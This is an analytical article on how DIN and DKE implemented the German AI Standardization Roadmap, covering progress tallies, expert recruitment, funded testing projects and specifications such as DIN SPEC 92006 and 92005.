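# Implementation of the German AI Standardization Roadmap by DIN and DKE

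## What the roadmap asked for and how progress was recorded

The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence is a national plan that lists the standards, research and laws its contributors think artificial intelligence (AI) needs. DIN and DKE published it in November 2020 and again in December 2022. DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, is a private body founded in 1917 that brings experts together to write technical standards. In 2021 it had 69 standards committees and about 36,000 experts, according to *Die Weichen stellen für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Elmas, 2021). DKE is the German commission for standards in electrical engineering, electronics and information technology, and belongs jointly to DIN and the engineering association VDE.

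A standard (*Norm*) is a technical document that experts adopt by consensus after the public has had a chance to object. DIN also publishes specifications, called DIN SPECs, which need less consensus and are quicker to produce.

The federal economics ministry (formerly BMWi, then BMWK, now BMWE) commissioned both editions. One of the twelve fields of action in the government's 2018 AI strategy, "Setting Standards", called for a joint project with DIN. Work started on 16 October 2019 at an event with over 300 participants, according to the English version of the first edition (DIN and DKE, 2021). About 300 experts in seven working groups wrote that edition. More than 570 experts in nine groups wrote the second, *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (DIN and DKE, 2022), which added financial services, energy and the environment, and the place of people and organizations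 in AI systems. DIN handed it to Robert Habeck, then economics minister, on 9 December 2022, according to DIN's *Standardization Roadmap AI*.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, between the two editions of the roadmap. The Act sets out in general terms what providers of high-risk AI systems must do, for example about risk management, data and human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Providers don't have to follow the standard, but DIN and DKE expected those who didn't to face more documentation. The Act has since become law, but Helfer (2025), in *Normung im Bereich der künstlichen Intelligenz (KI)*,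 described the standards as still being drafted.

### From the list to the committees

Each numbered item in the roadmap is a need (*Handlungsbedarf*). Some needs concern a missing standard, others an unsolved research problem or a gap in the law, so DIN first sorted them by addressee. Of the 78 needs in the first edition, 46 concerned standardization, 10 research and 11 legislation. The remaining 11 were notes, which were taken into account in the second edition. There were also five overarching recommendations, which were long-term aims addressed jointly to standardization, research and legislators. They bring the total to 83, the figure in DIN's progress brochure, *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024).

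DIN then held six workshops in the first quarter of 2021, with about 500 registrations in all, where participants discussed and ranked the needs. According to Elmas, who headed DIN's business development for AI, her team then recorded the responsible committee, a contact at DIN, possible new experts and the main points of the discussion for each need. The team also rated each need's urgency, using a survey of the participants, and its maturity, meaning whether the wording was explicit enough to act on.

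DIN then assigned each standardization need to the committees that covered its subject. The most important was the information technology committee, which contains the joint DIN and DKE committee on AI. Staff discussed the needs with committee members, aiming to have the needs added to the committees' work programmes.

By October 2022, DIN and DKE reported, 20 of the 46 standardization needs had gone into current projects or were already covered by current standards. Another 15 had gone into new projects. There had been no progress on the remaining 11, either because the committees lacked AI expertise or because the needs were still too vague.

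The 20 needs include some that DIN matched to documents older than the roadmap. For example, DIN matched the need on assessing IT security risks in AI systems to ISO/IEC 27005:2018, which was published two years before the roadmap's first edition. The figure of 15 also counts needs, although DIN and DKE also write of 15 new projects. In their own table, three of these needs share a single project, ISO/IEC 7699, and three more share a draft from one ad hoc group on AI classification.

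The other needs were handled outside the committees. Three research projects took up four of the ten research needs, and the working groups for the second edition reworked the other six. For the legislative needs, DIN wrote a position paper and presented the roadmap to the European Commission, members of the European Parliament, the German government and members of the Bundestag. In the paper, DIN asked, among other things, for money to help German experts take part in European and international committees, especially those from smaller companies, science and civil society. The effect of this lobbying is hard to measure, and the progress brochures list only the paper and the meetings, with no status for the legislative needs.

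A coordination group oversaw the process from May 2021. It had 17 members from industry, standardization, politics, science and civil society, and a mandate from the economics, research and labour ministries. It also selected "lighthouse projects", practical applications of AI meant to show which standards were missing.

The second edition followed much the same procedure. More than 900 people registered for its launch event on 26 January 2023, according to DIN's *Implementation of Results (Roadmap 2nd edition)* (2023). The stated aim was to adapt existing standards to the recommendations and to write new ones. A workshop on language technology followed on 1 June. DIN's *Implementation of the AI standardization roadmap* (2023) announced that it would discuss the needs in that field and find committees for them. By October 2024 DIN was listing a new joint working group on natural language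 processing. The workshop may well have led to this group, but the brochures do not link the two.

### The overarching recommendations

The first edition's five recommendations called for data reference models that let AI systems work together, a basic security standard for AI in all sectors, a quick initial check of how critical a system is, a national testing and certification programme called "Trusted AI", and practical cases to find out which standards are needed.

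The roadmap's second edition makes six recommendations, in which the terms "conformity assessment" and "certification" recur. Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organization meets stated requirements. Certification is conformity assessment in which an independent third party issues a certificate.

1. Develop, validate and standardize a cross-sector conformity assessment and certification programme for trustworthy AI.
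2. Establish data infrastructures and data quality standards for developing and validating AI systems.
3. Consider humans as part of the system in every phase of its life cycle.
4. Develop specifications for the conformity assessment of medical AI systems that go on learning.
5. Develop and deploy safe, trusted AI for mobility through best practices and assurance.
6. Develop overarching data standards and dynamic modelling techniques for efficient and sustainable AI systems.

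DIN and DKE made the first of these their top priority and asked the federal government to pay for it.

The measures that DIN's brochures list under each recommendation also mix new work with old. For the first edition's recommendation on practical cases, DIN names ISO/IEC TR 24030, an international collection of use cases. It was published in May 2021, six months after the roadmap, so work on it almost certainly began before the roadmap came out. The entry for the initial check is better evidence of new work, because it names ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, which was started in August 2022 under German leadership.

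The lists for the second edition have the same problem. Under mobility, DIN includes a VDE application rule from 2021, a year older than the recommendation. Under data standards and sustainability, the April and July 2024 lists contain ISO 14040 and ISO 14044, general standards for life-cycle assessment with no particular connection to AI. Both are gone from the October list. Two years after the second edition came out, the only measure listed for the third recommendation was a discussion in an ergonomics committee.

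### Four brochures, one moving tally

The main public record of the second edition's implementation is a short DIN brochure, *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024). DIN issued versions of it on 22 April, 9 July, 25 October and 4 December 2024.

All four give a total of 122 needs. Other DIN texts, including the roadmap summary *German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence (2nd Edition)*, give 116. The difference is the six overarching recommendations, which the summary counts separately. In the brochures, DIN describes the six as additional to the 122, but the categories add up to 122 only if the six are included. In December 2024 only 88 of the needs were addressed to standardization, although the summary calls all 116 "standardization needs".

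| Version (2024) | Standardization | Research | Legislation | Notes | Overarching recommendations | Shares of standardization needs by status, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 85 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 52, 20, 18, 10% |
| 9 July | 89 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 26, 25, 18, 15, 13, 3% |
| 25 October | 88 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 35, 27, 18, 13, 4, 3% |
| 4 December | 88 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 35, 29, 19, 11, 4, 2% |

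Between April and July, the number of needs under research fell by four and the number under standardization rose by four. By October, the number under standardization had fallen by one and the number under notes had risen by one. The last column does not measure progress, and the brochures give no reasons for the moves between categories.

DIN also changed the labels. In April they were "not yet addressed", "in preparation", "in progress" and "implemented". In July DIN added "partly implemented" and "will not be implemented", so a standardization need could change status between April and July without anyone working on it. This relabelling probably explains much of the disappearance of the 52% slice. Only the October and December versions, which are six weeks apart, use the same categories, labels and totals.

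The text of the brochures lists the status labels and percentages separately, without matching them, so it gives only upper and lower limits for each status. In December 2024 the largest share was 35%, so at most 31 of the 88 standardization needs were fully implemented. The smallest share was 2%, so the number could be as low as two. DIN had also given up on at least two needs, because "will not be implemented" is one of the six statuses. (The percentages are slightly rough, since no whole number out of 88 rounds to 29%.) For research, the largest share was 43%, or 6 of 14 needs.

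For the first edition, the largest status share in DIN's brochure of 5 February 2024 was 41%, so no status covered more than 19 of the 46 standardization needs. One of the four statuses was "addressed in edition 2", so some needs left the first edition's list by moving to the second's.

The December 2024 version appears to be the latest, which makes the published tally two years old. Standardization work has continued since then. In the 2025 annual report of its information technology committee, DIN credits funding from the economics ministry with speeding up work on new topics, but this does not show how many needs remain open.

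### Recruiting experts

Eleven of the first edition's standardization needs had stalled, partly because the responsible committees lacked AI expertise. DIN therefore made recruiting experts a separate aim. Under the second edition, it counted 247 recruited experts in April 2024, 289 in July, 316 in October and 346 in December.

DIN reports that 85 of those 346 joined standards committees and the other 261 joined working groups, a category that includes DIN SPEC groups, ad hoc groups and user circles. A user circle is an open group that DIN convenes to discuss a topic or project results with practitioners, so its members may contribute useful experience but do not necessarily draft anything. The figure of 85 is therefore the better guide to how much the committees grew, but it is an upper limit because the totals are cumulative and do not show how many people stayed active.

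The first edition's separate count had reached 181 by February 2024. It can't reliably be added to the 346 because the brochures do not show whether some people are counted in both.

DIN also breaks the 346 recruits down by sector. If its seven figures are in the same order as its seven labels, large companies supplied 109 experts, small and medium-sized companies 59, research institutes 56, universities 51, public authorities 29, associations 23, and foundations and other non-profit organizations 19. The order is very likely right, because the resulting shares are close to the known shares in the groups that wrote the second edition. Large companies, for instance, made up 30% of those groups and would be 32% of the recruits. The clearest difference is in foundations and non-profits, which fell from 9% of the roadmap's contributors to about 5% of the recruits, although the third recommendation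 had asked standards organizations and policymakers to promote balanced participation and named civil society as an example.

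## Publicly funded projects on existing standards and on AI testing

DIN looked for research projects to address the needs that were still open research questions. In February 2024, it credited five projects with work on six of the first edition's ten research needs. Apparently, the rail project safe.trAIn worked on two of them, and Certified AI, AI-readiness of standards, KI Absicherung and KIMEDS worked on one each. For the second edition, DIN also lists the AICRIS project.

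| Project | Lead | Period | Funder | What DIN credits it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-readiness of standards | DIN | January 2022 to June 2024 | Federal economics ministry | One research need (first edition) |
| Certified AI | Fraunhofer IAIS | March 2021 to December 2026 | Economics ministry of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia | One research need and the "Trusted AI" recommendation (first edition) |
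| safe.trAIn | Not in DIN's brochure | Not in DIN's brochure | Not in DIN's brochure | Two research needs (first edition) |
| AICRIS | Not in DIN's brochures | Not in DIN's brochures | Not in DIN's brochures | Three overarching recommendations (second edition) |

DIN gives safe.trAIn the most credit of the five projects, but the brochure doesn't identify the two needs or explain what the project did about them. The AI-readiness project and Certified AI are much better documented.

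### Checking existing standards for AI-readiness

AI-readiness (*KI-Tauglichkeit*) is the degree to which an existing standard permits AI-based methods in its area of application. A standard can hinder the use of AI without mentioning AI, for example by prescribing a procedure that only a person can carry out. The federal government's AI strategy called for a review of existing standards before the roadmap was published, and DIN describes the project as part of carrying out that strategy.

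The collection is far too large for experts to read through. It contained 34,830 standards in October 2023, according to Stehfest (2023), in *KI-Tauglichkeit des deutschen Normenwerks*, a presentation by a DIN project manager for health technologies. The project team therefore planned to have experts judge a small part of the collection and software judge the rest:

1. Specialists in AI and in standardization agree on evaluation criteria in workshops. The AI specialists come from the Fraunhofer Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Alliance, a group of German research institutes.
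2. Experts read selected standards and decide whether each has anything to do with AI. If it does, they ask whether it permits AI-based methods, such as software that evaluates diagnostic images.
3. They give each standard one of five labels: AI-ready, nearly AI-ready, severely limited, not AI-ready, or not relevant to AI.
4. The labelled standards serve as training data for a classifier, a program that learns to assign the same labels to standards it has not seen.
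5. The classifier screens the whole collection.

The team tried the method in three pilots, on cars, mechanical engineering and medicine. In Stehfest's medical examples, a standard on access control in health informatics was rated nearly AI-ready, one on quality tests for combined imaging methods was rated severely limited, and one on the safety of record-and-verify systems was rated not AI-ready. A standard on hangers for infusion bottles was rated not relevant to AI.

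By October 2023 the experts in the medical pilot had labelled 200 of 600 standards:

| Label | Standards | Share of all 200 | Share of the 76 relevant to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ready | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly AI-ready | 32 | 16% | 42% |
| Severely limited | 37 | 18.5% | 49% |
| Not AI-ready | 7 | 3.5% | 9% |
| Not relevant to AI | 124 | 62% | – |

Most of the first 200 medical standards are not relevant to AI, but all 76 that are relevant fall short in some way. If the other 400 were similar, about 230 of the 600 would be relevant. This is only a rough estimate, because Stehfest does not explain how the team chose the first 200.

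A label mainly gives a committee a reason to re-examine a standard. Stehfest was most interested in the nearly AI-ready group, which lacks a link to AI but may otherwise need little change. The team also wanted to recommend changes to individual standards, connect them with the committees' work programmes and recruit AI experts for committees that lacked them. Committees still have to use their own judgement, because the label measures only whether a standard allows for AI. A safety standard may rule out a learning system for good reason, and the committee would then be right to leave a "not AI-ready" text unchanged.

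The medical labels also show why the classifier was difficult to build. They include no AI-ready standards and only seven "not AI-ready" ones, so a program trained on them alone could not learn the first label and would have little to learn the second from. Accuracy would also be a poor measure of success, because a useless program that labelled every standard irrelevant would be right for 62% of the 200. The car and machinery pilots may have filled some of the gaps, but the collection covers many other fields.

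DIN aimed to build a prototype, and Stehfest calls the task a proof of concept. The tool was meant only to give committees an extra hint about possible blind spots and to explain why it had chosen a label. DIN's project page gives neither final results nor an accuracy figure, and it still describes the pilot phase as under way, although the project's funding period ended in June 2024. It is unclear, then, whether the classifier was ever good enough to screen the collection.

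The project's second, smaller goal was to work out what AI applications would require of SMART Standards, DIN's term for standards that software can read and apply directly. The project was to pass its findings to IDiS, DIN and DKE's initiative for digital standards. DKE (2024) describes IDiS as a network that runs workshops and pilot projects and represents German interests in international and European standards bodies.

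### Certified AI

Certified AI (*Zertifizierte KI*) deals with testing AI systems. It is a flagship project of KI.NRW, the AI platform of North Rhine-Westphalia, and the state's economics ministry funds it, according to DIN's *Certified AI*. Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute for data analysis and AI, coordinates the project. Its partners are the universities of Bonn and Cologne, RWTH Aachen and DIN. The associated partners are the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority, and about 25 other organizations from fields such as telecommunications, finance and chemicals.

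The project aims to make tests of different AI systems comparable. If two testers use different criteria, a buyer can't tell which of two certified products is more reliable. The partners are therefore developing a common test framework, and methods and software tools for carrying out the tests. Lawyers, philosophers and management researchers also work on the project, because developing the tests involves settling questions such as what counts as unfair treatment and who would pay for a certificate.

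Poretschkin's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* explains why ordinary software testing is not enough for AI systems. Testers usually break a program into small units, check each one and combine the results. A neural network usually has no such units, so testers have to check it as a whole, and its possible inputs may be practically unlimited. Testers can prove mathematically that the outputs of some network designs stay within certain limits, but this is not yet practical for many applications. An old test result may also no longer hold if an AI system keeps learning in use or receives data unlike its training data.

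DIN's role is to bring the project's results into standardization. DIN and the other partners run user circles, where practitioners check the results against real applications. Certified AI's online workspace has pages for two of the user circles in DIN's December 2024 brochure, one on transparency in neural networks and one on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). DIN counts user circle members among its recruited experts, so its national figure for recruited experts probably includes some from this project, which is funded by a single German state.

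DIN's project page describes a planned transfer into European and international standards but lists no resulting standard, although DIN SPEC 92006, on requirements for AI testing tools, covers a closely related topic. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Scaling AI Assessments* (2024) announced the project's symposium on tools and business models for AI testing, which was held in autumn 2024. A few months later, Fraunhofer IAIS opened a department that helps companies use AI in line with standards and the AI Act, according to its *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025).

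DIN lists Certified AI as the measure for the first edition's "Trusted AI" recommendation, and the dates fit, since the project began four months after that edition came out. But Fraunhofer IAIS was already working on the subject. Its *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2019) announced a white paper on AI certification in July 2019, three months before work on the roadmap started. Poretschkin, who leads the institute's team for AI assurance and certification, also headed the roadmap's working group on testing and certification. Such overlap is normal in standardization, which depends on specialists, but it means the roadmap may have endorsed a programme that its own contributors were already planning, and the project could well have gone ahead without the roadmap.

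### The Fraunhofer assessment catalogue

Fraunhofer IAIS has also published a catalogue for assessing AI applications, which works like a long questionnaire. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor goes through it in this order:

1. Describe the AI system and mark where it ends and the surrounding software begins.
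2. Describe its life cycle, from data collection to operation.
3. Rate how much harm a failure in each dimension could do, to decide which dimensions need a full analysis.
4. For each of those, set objectives and criteria, record the measures that meet them, and judge what risk remains.
5. Check for conflicts between dimensions and decide whether the system passes.

The third step keeps the work proportionate to the risk. In Poretschkin's examples, a program that predicts when a machine will need maintenance is unlikely to discriminate against anyone, so fairness needs little attention, but fairness is crucial for a program that helps a bank judge creditworthiness.

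In two papers, researchers in Graz tested how the catalogue works in practice. An Austrian research programme funded the papers, so they are not part of Certified AI or the roadmap.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald tried to certify part of RIOT, a 2018 art installation, in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025). Visitors watch a film of a riot while a webcam records their faces. A neural network classifies each face as angry, afraid, calm or surprised, and this determines how the film continues. The network came from EmoPy, an open-source project that nobody maintains any more.

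The researchers rated four dimensions as medium risk and analysed two of them, reliability and fairness. They judged that reliability could be certified once testing and documentation improved. Fairness failed the assessment because the developers had defined no fairness metrics and had hardly examined possible bias. In a normal certification, the developers would fix such faults and try again, but this trial had no development team to do so, and the researchers had to fill some gaps in the documentation with assumptions.

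Their criticisms of the catalogue itself apply more widely. They found it thorough but "cumbersome and time-consuming", with some nearly identical questions and little guidance on how to answer them. They did not report how many hours they spent, so the effort is hard to compare with that of other methods. The catalogue also relies on documentation and does not require the assessor to examine code, so it is almost unusable for a project that has only code. Another catalogue, from European public audit institutions, groups related questions together. The researchers thought it might be quicker to use, but it requires more expertise.

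For the second trial, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the emotion recognition system to improve and reassess it. Their baseline, meant to reproduce the original, classified 54% of faces correctly. This was well above the 25% expected from guessing, but technical tests showed that the model gave its chosen answer a probability of only about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread probability over the four emotions, was 1.38, close to the maximum of ln 4, or about 1.386. The model's probabilities were therefore almost the same for every answer and gave no useful warning of when it might be wrong.

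The team then built a larger network, added a third collection of images and labelled the faces by sex, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68%, average confidence to 79%, and entropy fell to 0.53. With the new labels they could also compare groups:

- The model was right for 70% of female faces and 66% of male faces.
- It was right for nearly 70% of white people, 67% of Asian people and 62% of Black people.
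- Accuracy was above 68% for ages up to 69, but only 46% for people aged 70 or over.

The researchers concluded that the system now met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. They accepted the poor result for older people because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They wrote that it would have to be fixed before the system was put to other uses.

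The catalogue clearly helped them find real faults, but the pass is weaker evidence because they assessed their own system and called the gaps between groups acceptable without giving a numerical limit. The accuracy figures from before and after are also not directly comparable, because the new one comes from a different mix of images. Confidence rose to 79%, but if that is an average over all predictions, the new model is overconfident, since it is right only 68% of the time.

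Autischer and colleagues stress that passing the catalogue also does not mean a system complies with the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and Fraunhofer completed it before the Act was final. Autischer and colleagues recommend it as preparation because a team that works through the questions during development produces better documentation and learns of the system's weaknesses earlier.

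### AICRIS and the cross-sector programme

In April 2024, DIN listed the joint committee on AI and ISO/IEC 42006 as measures under the top recommendation of the roadmap's second edition, the cross-sector certification programme. ISO/IEC 42006 was an international draft standard for bodies that audit AI management systems. By October, DIN had replaced the joint committee in this list with "Projekt AICRIS", which it also listed under the recommendation on medical AI. In December, it added AICRIS to the recommendation on mobility.

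The brochures give no description, funder or result for AICRIS, and unlike most of the other entries, it has no link. DIN's *Research projects Digitalization and AI* does not include it. There appears to be no other public account of the project, so its three listings can't count as evidence of progress. Certified AI, which was working on comparable tests at the time, is not listed under any of the second edition's recommendations.

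The closest match among documented plans comes from the BSI. In May 2022, seven months before the roadmap's second edition, *Evaluation Standards for Conformity Assessment of Trustworthy Cloud-based AI Applications* (Loevenich, 2022) presented a BSI plan for test criteria and methods that would work in any sector. Testers would start with the risks of a whole product, such as a car, and work out what those risks require of each AI component. They would then test the components against general criteria and combine the results into a judgement on the product. The same method was meant to serve for both self-assessment and independent certification, and to be affordable for small companies.

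Loevenich named Certified AI as a research partner and DIN, VDE, the European AI standards committee JTC 21 and its international counterpart SC 42 as partners for standardization. The timetable ran from 2022 to 2025 and ended with a transfer into European or ISO standards. The plan also included separate work on health care, cars and finance. The health care and car work matches the medical and mobility recommendations under which DIN lists AICRIS. AICRIS may therefore have grown out of this plan, but this is a guess, since Loevenich does not use the name.

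According to d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, the BSI has since published a catalogue of almost 100 test criteria for AI in finance from the AICRIV-Finanz project. There is no evidence that this is the same project as AICRIS, despite the similar name.

The federal economics ministry has paid for at least one other project that contributes directly to an AI standard. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes 30 months of work by companies, researchers and standards experts on measuring uncertainty in AI systems, as part of developing the international specification ISO/IEC TS 25223. DIN's 2024 brochures do not mention the project, so they do not cover everything the ministry has financed.

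## Specifications launched from the roadmap's needs

DIN's 2024 brochures also list the specifications that it counts as part of the second edition's implementation. They listed 7 in April, 10 in July, 12 in October and 13 in December. Twelve of the 13 are DIN SPECs, some produced with a partner such as DKE. The other is DIN/TS 92004, a technical specification from a standing committee.

### How a need becomes a DIN SPEC

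Many needs are too broad to write a specification for, so small groups narrow them first. In April 2024, DIN listed three ad hoc groups for this purpose, covering attacks against AI systems, IT security, and validating models and assessing their risks. User circles can also show where practitioners lack guidance. There were two in April and four by October, when the topics included the AI Act and cloud-based AI services. DIN does not record which group led to which specification. The October brochure lists no ad hoc groups, although DIN/DKE (2024) had presented one on AI testing on 30 September.

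The next steps follow a fixed procedure called PAS, short for "publicly available specification". The business plan that DIN (2023) published for DIN DKE SPEC 99002, on railway terminology, describes it:

1. An initiator, in this case Siemens Mobility, proposes a topic. DIN publishes a business plan with the scope, schedule and funding, and anyone can comment or apply to join.
2. The chairman of DIN's executive board decides whether the project goes ahead.
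3. At a kick-off meeting, the participants who approve the plan form a temporary consortium and elect a leader. The consortium needs at least three members from different organizations, but they don't have to represent different interests.
4. The consortium writes the text. Each organization has one vote, and a simple majority decides. Abstentions don't count.
5. DIN reviews and publishes the text. The foreword names only the members who voted for it.

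A standard needs broader agreement than a specification. Before adopting a standard, DIN has to publish a draft and give the public time to object, usually four months, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025*. DIN planned no public draft for the railway terminology specification, and a consortium normally closes to new members after the kick-off meeting. Anyone who misses the business plan therefore has little chance to influence the text.

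Apart from staff of DIN and VDE, the membership list names 37 experts, 11 of them from Siemens companies. The others come mainly from rail operators, suppliers, testing organizations and universities, and none come from a passenger association or trade union. This makeup probably matters little for a list of technical terms, but it would matter more for a document on fair lending or police work.

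DIN SPECs can also take longer than planned. DIN expected the railway terminology to take about six months from September 2023, but it came out in March 2025, after almost 18 months. The specification on AI testing tools took 22 months. The fastest with known dates, on police uses of AI, took seven months. Skipping the objection period saves some time, but a small group can still spend well over a year on its text.

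A DIN/TS falls between a DIN SPEC and a standard. A permanent standards committee writes it, but DIN publishes it as a pre-standard (*Vornorm*) and classes it as a document with limited consensus. Both a DIN SPEC and a DIN/TS can later become the basis for a standard.

### AI testing tools: DIN SPEC 92006

Of these specifications, DIN SPEC 92006 has the clearest link to the roadmap. *DIN SPEC 92006* (Kaharova, Komenda et al., 2026) traces its origin to need 03-05 of the roadmap's second edition, which called for criteria for tools that test AI systems. Its 25 authors include Poretschkin of Fraunhofer IAIS. DIN accepted the business plan in April 2024, published the specification in February 2026, and lists it as current (DIN, 2026).

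The specification covers tools that evaluate properties such as robustness, cybersecurity, reliability and discrimination. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* excludes tools that check an AI system's documentation, and tools for testing AI systems that affect safety and health at work.

DIN (2026) groups the requirements under nine headings. In a hypothetical example of their use, a tester wants to know whether a model that recognizes traffic signs still works in poor light, and has found a tool that darkens test images and measures the loss of accuracy.

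1. **Intended function:** The tester writes down the objective, which is to measure accuracy at five levels of darkness, and confirms that the tool does this.
2. **Correctness:** The tester runs the tool on 100 images for which a simple model is already known to give 90 right answers. The tool should report 90%.
3. **Protection against alteration, protection against loss, and authorized use:** The tester restricts access to the tool and the results, keeps a backup and uses checksums to reveal later changes.
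4. **Documentation and traceability:** The tester records the settings and the versions of the model, tool and images, so that a colleague can trace every result to its inputs.
5. **Reproducibility and reliability:** The tester repeats the run with the same settings. If accuracy in the dark is 81% the first time and 88% the second, the tester has to find the cause before using either figure.

The specification also recommends that tools be easy to automate, configure and connect to other software. It describes an "AI testing tool card", a short profile with 13 fields that would let buyers compare tools quickly. In this case, the card would show that the tool tests a trained model for robustness, that it works for image classification, and whether it needs access to the model's internal workings.

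The nine headings concern the quality of the tool, not of the AI system. A tool could meet all the requirements and correctly rate a model as poor. The tester would still have to decide how much accuracy the model may lose. The result also depends on the test images. DIN (2026) published a separate specification on test data sets, DIN SPEC 92007, in June 2026, too late for the brochures to cover it.

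### Uncertainty: DIN SPEC 92005

DIN SPEC 92005 covers uncertainty quantification, which means estimating how likely a model's output is to be wrong. The estimates are useful only if they are well calibrated. For example, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence should be right. The rebuilt emotion recognition system in Graz was probably not well calibrated.

The specification first defines terms and explains where uncertainty comes from. An annex distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and remains however much data the developer collects, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned and can shrink with more data. DIN (2024) sets out requirements and recommendations under 12 headings, including calibration, overconfidence, awareness of the situation, and integration into the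 wider system. People should also be able to understand both the uncertainty estimates and the method behind them.

Two use cases show how this works. In one, a drone combines uncertain camera detections of a landing pad with other information as it descends. In the other, a traffic sign recognition model has an "uncertainty wrapper", because a model's own confidence can be misleading. The wrapper is a separate component that estimates the model's uncertainty from additional information, which could include the weather.

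A temporary consortium wrote the specification, with Michael Kläs of Fraunhofer IESE as deputy chair. Höhndorf expected it in September 2023 (*DIN SPEC 92005*). It became available in January 2024, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, although the edition is dated March 2024. DIN still lists it as current.

### Explainability: DIN SPEC 92001-3

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system reaches its results. *DIN SPEC 92001-3* (Olschewski, Bluhm and colleagues, 2023) is a guide to methods for improving it at every stage of a model's life cycle, in any field. Its 24 authors again include Poretschkin, and three others also worked on the testing tools specification. DIN published the guide in August 2023 and lists it as current.

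The guide is the third part of a series, after a quality model and a part on robustness. *AI at work* (2021) reported in August that the guide was already in progress and was expected to set requirements. The roadmap's second edition came out 16 months later, so it can't have prompted the guide, although the first edition might have. However, AI Standards Hub's *DIN SPEC 92001-3* (2023) describes the finished text as "not a requirements specification" but a basis for writing specific requirements later. Developers can use it to choose a method, but it isn't enough on its own for an auditor to pass or fail a system.

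### Risks over the life cycle: DIN/TS 92004

The joint committee's working group on AI quality and test methods developed DIN/TS 92004. It began work in May 2022, seven months before the roadmap's second edition came out, and DIN published the specification in July 2024. DIN's catalogue still listed the July 2024 edition in May 2026.

The specification helps developers, providers and operators find and analyse the risks of a system that uses machine learning. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it has three objectives: reliability, avoiding unwanted bias, and autonomy and control. For each, it links possible sources of risk to the objective and gives guidance on analysing them. DIN (2024) shows how this works for bias:

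- Identify the sensitive characteristics of groups or individuals who might be at a disadvantage.
- Analyse and measure bias in the data.
- Check whether any bias could have legal or regulatory consequences.

Users of the specification assess autonomy and control by examining how people and the AI system share tasks, and whether the people affected have enough information. All three objectives have close counterparts in the Fraunhofer assessment catalogue, but DIN/TS 92004 leaves out risk mitigation, so it can support only the first part of a company's risk management.

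### The other specifications

The brochures list nine more specifications. At least five have come out since the last brochure in December 2024, so the groups have finished more than its list shows.

| Document | Subject | First listed in 2024 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN SPEC 91512-1 | Fairness of AI in finance | April | September 2025, as DIN SPEC 91512 |
| DIN DKE SPEC 99002 | Terminology for AI in railways | April | March 2025 |
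| DIN SPEC 91550-1 | Digital reporting of food surpluses | April | Probably by October 2024 |
| DIN DKE SPEC 99004 | Operating conditions for driverless trains | July | May 2025 |
| DIN SPEC 91516 | Human driving performance as a guide for AI in trains | July | July 2025 |
| DIN SAE SPEC 91518 | Metadata for traffic scenes in automated driving | October | Still a project in December 2024 |
| DIN SPEC 91526 | Knowledge graphs for language models | October | Still a project in December 2024 |
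| DIN SPEC 91527 | Monitoring AI systems in operation | October | December 2025 |
| DIN SPEC 91528 | Transparency requirements for specific applications | December | Still a project in December 2024 |

The date for food surpluses is an inference from DIN's links in October 2024. DIN linked that entry to a finished document in its publisher's shop, as it did for the specifications already in print, and linked unfinished projects to their business plans.

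Some of the published texts are narrower than their titles suggest. DIN's *Fairness of AI-based applications in the financial sector* (2025) gives companies a process for choosing and justifying a measure of fairness, because no single definition suits every case. Its use cases cover only fairness between groups, and only in systems that sort people or things into classes. They leave out systems that produce scores, which is a serious gap because credit scores are so common in finance. It also does not explain how to correct an unfair system.

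The monitoring specification (DIN, 2025) describes methods for detecting when an AI system's performance declines in use, explains when each is suitable, and provides reference implementations for example cases. It excludes cybersecurity monitoring.

Two of the three railway specifications came from safe.trAIn, according to DIN's *Safe.trAIn*. DIN DKE SPEC 99004 classifies the conditions in which a driverless train is designed to operate. The third, DIN SPEC 91516, describes human driving performance for developers of perception and control systems. DIN notes that this specification does not set the performance values a driverless train would need for authorization.

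### The missing police specification

DIN SPEC 91517, on police uses of AI, was on the list in July 2024 but not in October. DIN gave no reason for the omission. According to DIN, the project started on 8 October 2024, 17 days before the October brochure. DIN published the specification in May 2025.

DIN's *Requirements for trustworthy AI methods in police applications* (2025) covers technical, legal and ethical requirements for face and voice recognition, object recognition and text analysis. It aims to put existing ethical values into practice rather than define new ones. The specification came from VIKING, a project on AI for police investigations that the federal research ministry funded, according to DIN's *VIKING*.

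DIN may have removed the specification because it belonged to VIKING and did not address a need in the roadmap. The two specifications from safe.trAIn also came from a funded project and stayed on the list, but safe.trAIn was an official lighthouse project of the roadmap. DIN has not confirmed this explanation.

### Evidence of use

There is little public evidence that companies use these specifications. Most are free to download, which should help adoption, but DIN does not publish download figures alongside them. Kläs recommends DIN SPEC 92005 but admits that he is "somewhat biased" as its deputy chair. His institute also invites companies to contact it for help applying the requirements, so his recommendation does not show that others have adopted the specification.

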